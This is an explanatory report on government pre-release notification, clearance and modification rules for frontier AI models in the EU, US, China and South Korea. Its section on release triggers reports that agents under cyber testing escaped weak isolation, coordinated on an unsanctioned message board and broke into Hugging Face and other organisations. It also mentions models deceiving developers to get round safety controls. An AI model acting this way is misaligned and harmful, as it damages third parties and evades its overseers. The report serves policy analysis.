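# Pre-release notification and government-ordered changes to frontier AI models

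## What notification, clearance and modification orders are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build such models, and for most of the field's history they alone decided when to release them. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner.

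Several governments now want a say before developers release frontier AI models. A notification duty requires a developer to tell an authority about a model but leaves the developer free to proceed. A clearance rule bars the developer from releasing the model until an authority approves it or a waiting period ends. A modification order is a binding demand that the developer change the model or the system around it. The European Union's AI Act already contains notification duties. Most federal measures in the United States are voluntary or still proposals.

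### From training run to published weights

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Laws usually measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in all this training. Belfield notes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but capabilities often become known only after training or even deployment. Computing power is a proxy that officials can use earlier. A government can therefore act before a training run starts by requiring the developer to give notice or, in the strictest version Belfield considers, to get approval first, as is required for rocket launches.

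The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model in its own work. This can last for weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, went into widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a 24-hour review before this use, the company's first of that kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover this stage, although a thief could already steal the model and the model could already do harm inside the company. Governments may still learn about the model by testing it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside evaluators, including government organisations.

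In a partner preview, the developer gives selected organisations access to the model under contract. Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work. It announced roughly 50 partners in early April and about 150 more on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A government can ask to see the model before the partners do, or help choose the partners.

The public then gets access through an app or an interface that connects customers' software to the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, tighten a technical safeguard or switch the model off. It may also release different versions to different groups at this stage. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026 and sold Claude Fable 5, a version with extra precautions, to the public. A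 government order can still take effect at this stage because one company controls the servers.

That control ends if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download, run and alter the model. A government can therefore act usefully on an open-weight model only before publication. Some developers publish the weights on the first day and others never do, so not every model passes through every stage.

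### The ladder of interventions

A publication duty is the mildest form of intervention. The developer has to publish certain facts, but no official has to approve them, and the developer keeps its own schedule. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would work partly this way, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models.

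A notification duty requires developers to give information to an authority, which may learn things that the public does not. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with potential military applications, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Under such a duty, the developer can train, use and release the model while officials review the information. Officials need a separate power to act on any concerns.

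A notification rule can include a waiting period. Under American merger law, for example, the parties to a large deal file with the antitrust agencies and may not close until a set time, usually 30 days, has passed. A similar rule for AI would let the developer keep training, testing and using the model in-house, but not release it until the period ended. If the authority did nothing by then, the release could go ahead. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, allows up to 30 days for government access, but developers participate voluntarily.

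Under full clearance, a developer cannot proceed until the authority approves, and it has to persuade the authority that the product is safe, as a drug company must persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this "approval regulation" and point out that it could apply to training, to the publication of weights or to access through the developer's servers. A developer that needs approval only for release can use the model internally during the review, whereas one that needs approval for training has no model to use yet. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, but it has not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). China already requires approval before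 release, according to Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026).

A modification order goes further into the company's work because officials decide something about the product itself. Belfield writes that if a model has not been shown to be acceptably safe, a regulator might demand more tests, more safeguards in deployment, or more training on different data. For example, an authority might tell a company to add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, to block help with hacking. Before release, the order can be a condition of clearance, so the company cannot release the model until it has complied. After release, the company might be allowed to keep serving customers until a deadline, or it might have to restrict the model at once.

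Withdrawal takes a model away from people who already use it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman calls this a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. A developer under a withdrawal order can usually keep the weights, repair the model and argue its case, though the June order also affected internal deployment because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

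### Why act before release, and why not

Pre-release review had little official support in Washington until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that it would not make the model generally available. Over a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security. Anthropic chose to restrict the model and states that even its internal scaling policy did not require this. Three days after the announcement, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, and on 17 April the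 administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Just that March, the White House had published a framework that aimed to leave AI companies largely free. By early May it was considering a formal government review of new models, Axios reported, though some officials wanted first access without any power to block release. In Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, made review voluntary and did not require proof of safety before release. Mythos was probably not the only cause, since a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a plan to test models before government bodies use them was already under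 way.

The case for acting early is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. Copies spread quickly, and removing a model's safeguards takes little money or expertise. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed every guardrail. An order to the original developer would not change or remove those versions.

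For models that stay on the developer's servers, the argument is about speed. A developer can switch such a model off, but misuse can begin on the day of release, while a software flaw stays open until somebody writes a patch and somebody else installs it. A period of restricted access gives defenders a head start. By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's own count, though flaws still have to be fixed once they are found. GZERO Media also notes that Mythos Preview reportedly reached some unauthorised users despite the restrictions. Mark and Scher point out that governments tend to regulate after a disaster, as when the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that a society could recover in the same way from an AI system more capable than people.

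But review also causes delay, which can harm safety as well as revenue, since a model that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's owner find it first. The length of the American review window was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft of May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order settled on 30. How much delay a review causes depends on when it starts. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February, and many partners had already been using it for several weeks when it was announced on 7 April. A 30-day review that began on the first day of internal use would have run until 26 March and could have kept some of those partners waiting, while a 90-day review would have kept them all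 waiting until late May. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's staff used an early version in February, and officials who test an early version may have to test again.

The other basic objection is that officials would be judging on thin evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that there are few systematic tests of how reliably AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) work, that these tests lack common standards, and that some faults may appear only in real use. Officials can also lack access to a model. GZERO Media reports that the main US civilian cybersecurity agency still could not use Mythos Preview weeks after its announcement. Better evidence is possible for some capabilities. Within six days of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the model's hacking skills and found that it could complete all 32 steps of a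 simulated attack on a corporate network, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). The institute has staff who can run such tests quickly, but it has no power to enforce anything based on the results.

So the objection seems weaker for a narrow, testable skill like hacking than for a general verdict that a model is safe. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the broader objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that a single licensing body could master all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure it. He also thinks Mythos makes a hands-off policy unlikely to work. Thin evidence counts most against clearance, which requires an official to reach a verdict, and much less against notification, which is a way to get evidence.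 It also offers little reassurance about open weights, since evidence from real use arrives after copies are already in circulation.

### Statute, executive order, agency rule and agreement

The same intervention can bind every developer or none, depending on its legal form. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can place duties on private companies, set penalties and give an agency new powers. Mark and Scher argue that clearance for AI models in the United States would need a statute, because American courts expect Congress itself to authorise an agency to decide questions of great economic and political weight.

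Senate negotiators have been working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, Baker Botts explains. Both drafts are only proposed statutes, so neither imposes any obligations. In early December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described federal guardrails as an uphill task for the Congress that takes office in 2027.

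An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It relies on powers the Constitution or Congress has already granted, so it can more easily require officials to build a testing programme than require a company to submit to one. Any later president can rescind it. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

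Agencies make rules under powers granted by statute. A valid rule binds companies much as a statute does, but a court can strike it down if the agency has exceeded its powers. The agency must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, and Mark and Scher worry that this procedure may be too slow for AI. An agency can also use its existing powers to issue an order to a single company, and can do so in a day. The order against Fable 5 was of this kind and was based on export control, which long predates frontier models.

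Under a voluntary agreement, the developer consents and can generally withdraw. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, reviews models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under such agreements, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary and deals largely with internal and external auditors, according to AP. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Axios reported in May that the leading developers saw cooperation as a way to avoid harsher measures. To make refusal more expensive, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration that month to withhold government contracts from any large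 developer whose models fail a security review, CNA reported.

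## Binding duties to notify: who must report, what and when

A developer planning a very large training run in late 2026 must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing how large the run will be. California requires no notice at that stage, but the developer must publish a report before release and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models in-house. In China, the duty begins when a company offers a service to the public. Officials tend to learn little from early notices because the model does not exist yet, but waiting for test results tends to delay notification.

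### The European notice of a training run

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is a provider, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission may also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

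According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies plan large runs and reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a provider should estimate the total computing power before it starts the main training run and notify the Commission if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep tracking its use of computing power for the rest of the model's life. Open-weight models are not exempt from this duty to notify, according to the European Commission's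 *General FAQ*.

The notice can be short. The guidelines list two items in particular: the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent. Providers do not have to include test results or a planned release date, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but little about what it will do.

A provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and, under the guidelines, should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. Planned safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider's other duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission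 accepts them, the model is no longer classified as presenting systemic risk, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The argument should become easier to make for models just above the threshold as more advanced models are released, because the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

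These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 and 52. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will enforce the Act as the guidelines interpret it.

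### The Model Report

Providers give a fuller account of the model in a second document, the Model Report. They file it with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, through the same secure system as the first document. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out the report's contents and timing. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a provider to show that it meets the Act's binding duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. A provider that does not sign must explain to the AI Office how it will comply instead, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

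In the Model Report, the developer describes how it built the model, what the model can do and how people will use it, including any use in developing other models. It justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. It gives the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each so that officials can judge the scoring. It also describes the safeguards and how it protects the weights against theft, and includes the available reports from outside evaluators. Finally, it must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

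Signatories must finish a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, but the report is due only by the time they do so. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version without delay. The AI Office gets earlier access to each signatory's Framework, a general description of how the company manages risk. Signatories must finalize the Framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office access within five business days. That could leave officials about a week to read it before release, but the Framework does not contain the new model's test results.

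The Code therefore does not create a period for review before release. A developer may share its findings early, and the AI Office can ask questions at any time, but the Model Report is not due until customers can already use the model. The Commission's separate powers to demand changes do not depend on this timetable.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

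Much of SB 53 requires developers to publish information, which state officials see at the same time as the public. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise the model's capabilities and limitations and the results of its safety assessments. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year.

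Other duties require developers to notify the government directly. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours.

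The reasoning behind this mixture is that companies know far more about their models than officials do, while officials have to decide on policy before the evidence is complete. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check the claims. The report favours this approach but says California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the notices, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it.

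New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, resembles California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November, before the other requirements take effect.

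Illinois followed with SB 315. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that it introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028. An audit differs from a notice or a publication because an outsider checks whether the company has met its duties. Audits take place yearly rather than at each release, so a model released just after one audit could be on the market for most of a year before the next. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Several bills in Congress would require incident reports or pre-deployment evaluations, but none had become law as of late November 2026.

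### One model under both systems

Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP at a constant rate. The Commission's shortcut for some large language models estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). By that formula, the run could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The run would need roughly 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips operating at half their peak speed.

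The run uses 2 x 10^24 FLOP a day, so it reaches the 10^25 threshold on day 5. The company knew before training began that the planned total was 20 times the threshold. If it settled the plan ten days before training began, its notice is due by day 4, before the model reaches the threshold. If it had learned only on day 5 that it had reached the threshold, the notice would be due by day 19. The permitted error makes no practical difference. Even if the true total were 30 per cent lower, it would be 14 times the threshold, and the run would reach 10^25 on day 8.

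The company's training run crosses California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP on day 50, but the company doesn't have to send the state anything that day. It already counts as a frontier developer because it has begun to train such a model, and its revenue of $700 million last year makes it a large one. It must therefore publish a framework and send the quarterly summaries. With revenue of $400 million, it would have neither duty, but it would still have to publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical incidents.

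Now suppose that staff begin to use the finished model on day 120 and the company releases it on day 180. In Europe, a company that has signed the Code must settle its Framework by day 32 and deliver the Model Report by day 180, or by about day 201 if the AI Office accepts a delay. In California, the company must publish its transparency report before the release on day 180. The summary of internal risk may come later. If the company sent its last one on day 119, the next would be due around day 210, a month after the release.

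The Commission thus knows of the model almost six months before release but may know only its size. California may learn nothing specific about the model until shortly before release, when it gets a public safety report.

### China and South Korea

China's duty depends on the service a company offers, not the size of its model. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Companies that offer them must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The filing procedure comes from older rules for recommendation algorithms, which give a company ten working days to file after its service starts. Compliance Week notes that in practice generative AI services need approval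 before release, even though the written duty is to assess and file.

Article 2 of the same measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally for months without a filing under these measures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, goes beyond this rule. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and to set thresholds in advance.

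South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European law, it uses a training-compute threshold: Article 32 applies to AI systems above a level that the government sets by decree. The decree sets this level at 10^26 FLOP and adds further criteria. Companies responsible for such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. This submission contains more than the European notification, but the Act does not require it before release and leaves the details to the minister.

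### What a release trigger misses

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had also hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to an AP story published by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

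A duty that starts at release would not have helped Hugging Face, because the harm came from the developer's internal test. Neither California's transparency report nor the EU's Model Report would have been due yet for an unreleased model, and China's rules would not have applied to this kind of test. The Commission might have received an Article 52 notice months earlier, but the training compute figure in it would not have shown that hundreds of agents were about to run in a weakly isolated test.

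Incident-reporting duties fit the case better. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the Act's requirement that providers report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". It is debatable whether this duty covers a model that is still being tested. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines, however, treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and the Code applies incident reporting from that point on. The Commission's reading seems better, since Article 52 would make little sense if the Act ignored every model still in training. But it gives weaker grounds for applying the duty to a model that a company never intends to sell in Europe.

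California's list of critical incidents also fits this attack poorly. According to the National Law Review, the list includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's safety controls. SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company might not count as any of these unless the agents had deceived OpenAI itself. If the incident did qualify, the 15-day reporting period would have run from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July to 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended.

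Of these duties, California designed only SB 53's quarterly summaries specifically for internal deployment, and they are infrequent enough that one could have missed all six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview's internal use. A notice at first internal use would be more informative than a training notice, because by then the developer has a model to test. It need not add much work, since Anthropic already held a 24-hour review at that point. Such a notice alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but it could have given officials a reason to ask how the company isolates its agents.

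Using public information up to August 2026, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Compute thresholds and later gains in capability

A compute threshold makes a two-week deadline workable, but a model can become more capable after its main training run. European law partly addresses this by counting cumulative compute. If a provider uses 9 x 10^24 FLOP on the main run and another 2 x 10^24 on fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour), the total of 1.1 x 10^25 triggers a notice. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the provider discards, so if a provider generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

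However, the count has gaps. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. A company could spend 2 x 10^26 FLOP on a large model, 20 times the threshold, and distil it into a small one using 8 x 10^24, and the small model would stay under the threshold. The count also excludes extra computing time per answer and access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that computation at the time of use, together with further training, has greatly improved models' ability to solve complex problems.

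For models already in the class, the Code covers some of these changes. A signatory must update its Model Report if further training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the new assessment and the update before customers get the changed version. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California requires a new transparency report for a substantial modification. These requirements do not extend to models that were too small to be covered in the first place.

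The threshold can also catch too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that its safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urge the Commission to update the figure and explore thresholds based on capability. According to the Act's recital on Mishcon de Reya's site, the threshold should change with technology and be supplemented by capability benchmarks. The Commission can change the threshold itself, but the text as of July 2026 still has 10^25. California's higher threshold and revenue test cover fewer companies, but they leave a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few sales with lighter duties.

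A pure capability test would remove the problem of distilled models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI this way, with no fixed compute threshold. That works in a report, but a company facing a legal deadline needs to know in advance whether it is covered. Compute therefore seems the better trigger for an early notice, and tested capability for a second notice before internal use or release. The European law allows both triggers, but the Commission's guidelines currently base the automatic duty to notify on compute alone. A highly capable model below the compute threshold is covered only if the Commission designates it.

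The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Trigger | Content and recipient | Clock | Type and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseen | Compute estimate and method, to the Commission | Two weeks at most | Notice to government; in force since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Placing a systemic-risk model on the market | Risk assessment, test results and safeguards, to the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Report to government under a voluntary code |
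| California SB 53, transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 FLOP | Capabilities, limitations and safety results, to the public | Before deployment | Duty to publish; in force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53, internal use | Internal use by a developer with revenue above $500 million | Summary of catastrophic risk, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Notice to government; in force since January 2026 |
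| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | Incident report, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Notice to government; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer; safety incident | Safety protocols to the public, incident reports to the state | 72 hours for incidents | Duty to publish and notice to government; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
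| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer under the state's law | Independent compliance audit | Every year | Audit duty; begins in 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing, to the Cyberspace Administration | Before launch in practice | Filing that works as clearance; in force since August 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Results of risk management, to the Minister of Science and ICT | No deadline tied to release in the Act | Notice to government; in force since January 2026 |

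## Federal review before release in the United States

US federal law has no notification requirement like those in Europe or California, but for just under 15 months an executive order required the largest developers to report to the federal government. Since January 2025, federal review has depended on agreements and requests, and the administration has kept its newest rules secret.

### From compulsory reports to testing agreements

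President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require companies to report if they were developing or planning to develop a very large model. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, as De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights against theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not give officials the power to delay a release. The reporting requirement ended when President Trump rescinded the order, and no other compulsory federal reporting replaced it.

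Voluntary testing continued under 2024 agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does this testing, which expanded in May 2026 to include Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service points out that the first agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. The May expansion brought in more developers, but transparency may have worsened, since De Mooy writes that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

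### How Executive Order 14409 works

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a review process, according to the text in the Federal Register. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

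The first step is a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone design a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

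The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides whether a model meets the threshold. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development. Designation does not itself oblige the developer to do anything. It mainly identifies models that the government wants to examine and that defenders might use. Under another part of the order, these defenders include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

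Next, the developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", and public release can come later still. News reports often describe it simply as a review before public release. If a developer used the full 30 days and then ran a two-week partner preview, the public would wait 44 days. The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access misuses it).

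The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and calls the list potentially the most consequential part of the process. She argues that without published criteria, researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for access.

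The clause denying any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance limits only what officials can do under section 3, and a later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Trump called off the signing of the May draft at short notice. The draft's voluntary 90-day window would have run up to a model's wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it seems, because the 90 days could have included a partner preview, whereas the 30 days come before one.

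### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June 2026, but that day it released the model only to a small group of partners. The company said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, that the government had asked for a limited preview, and that it had told the government who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became widely available on 9 July, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

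The delay was 13 days, well under 30. But OpenAI's partners already had the model, so the delay fell between partner release and public release, and section 3 sets no review period for that stage. The framework that officials were supposed to write also did not exist yet. De Mooy argues that the episode left basic matters undefined, including when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. She proposes a fixed maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

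Not every review led to a public delay of this kind. According to Forlini, Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Staff went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August, but the administration did not plan to publish it. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that material was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark, but not for the framework.

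Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. This seems broader than the cyber test in the order, since a national security risk could also be biological or chemical. But the framework excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release. Officials from various agencies review the models, and companies were encouraged to submit ones that are nearly ready for launch.

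During the review, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Axios reported that "employees" would also have limited access to the models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts internal deployment, which most release-based rules do not cover, and a developer could lose a month of internal use as well as a month of sales. The limit may instead apply to government employees, because the order attaches its insider-risk conditions to the government's access.

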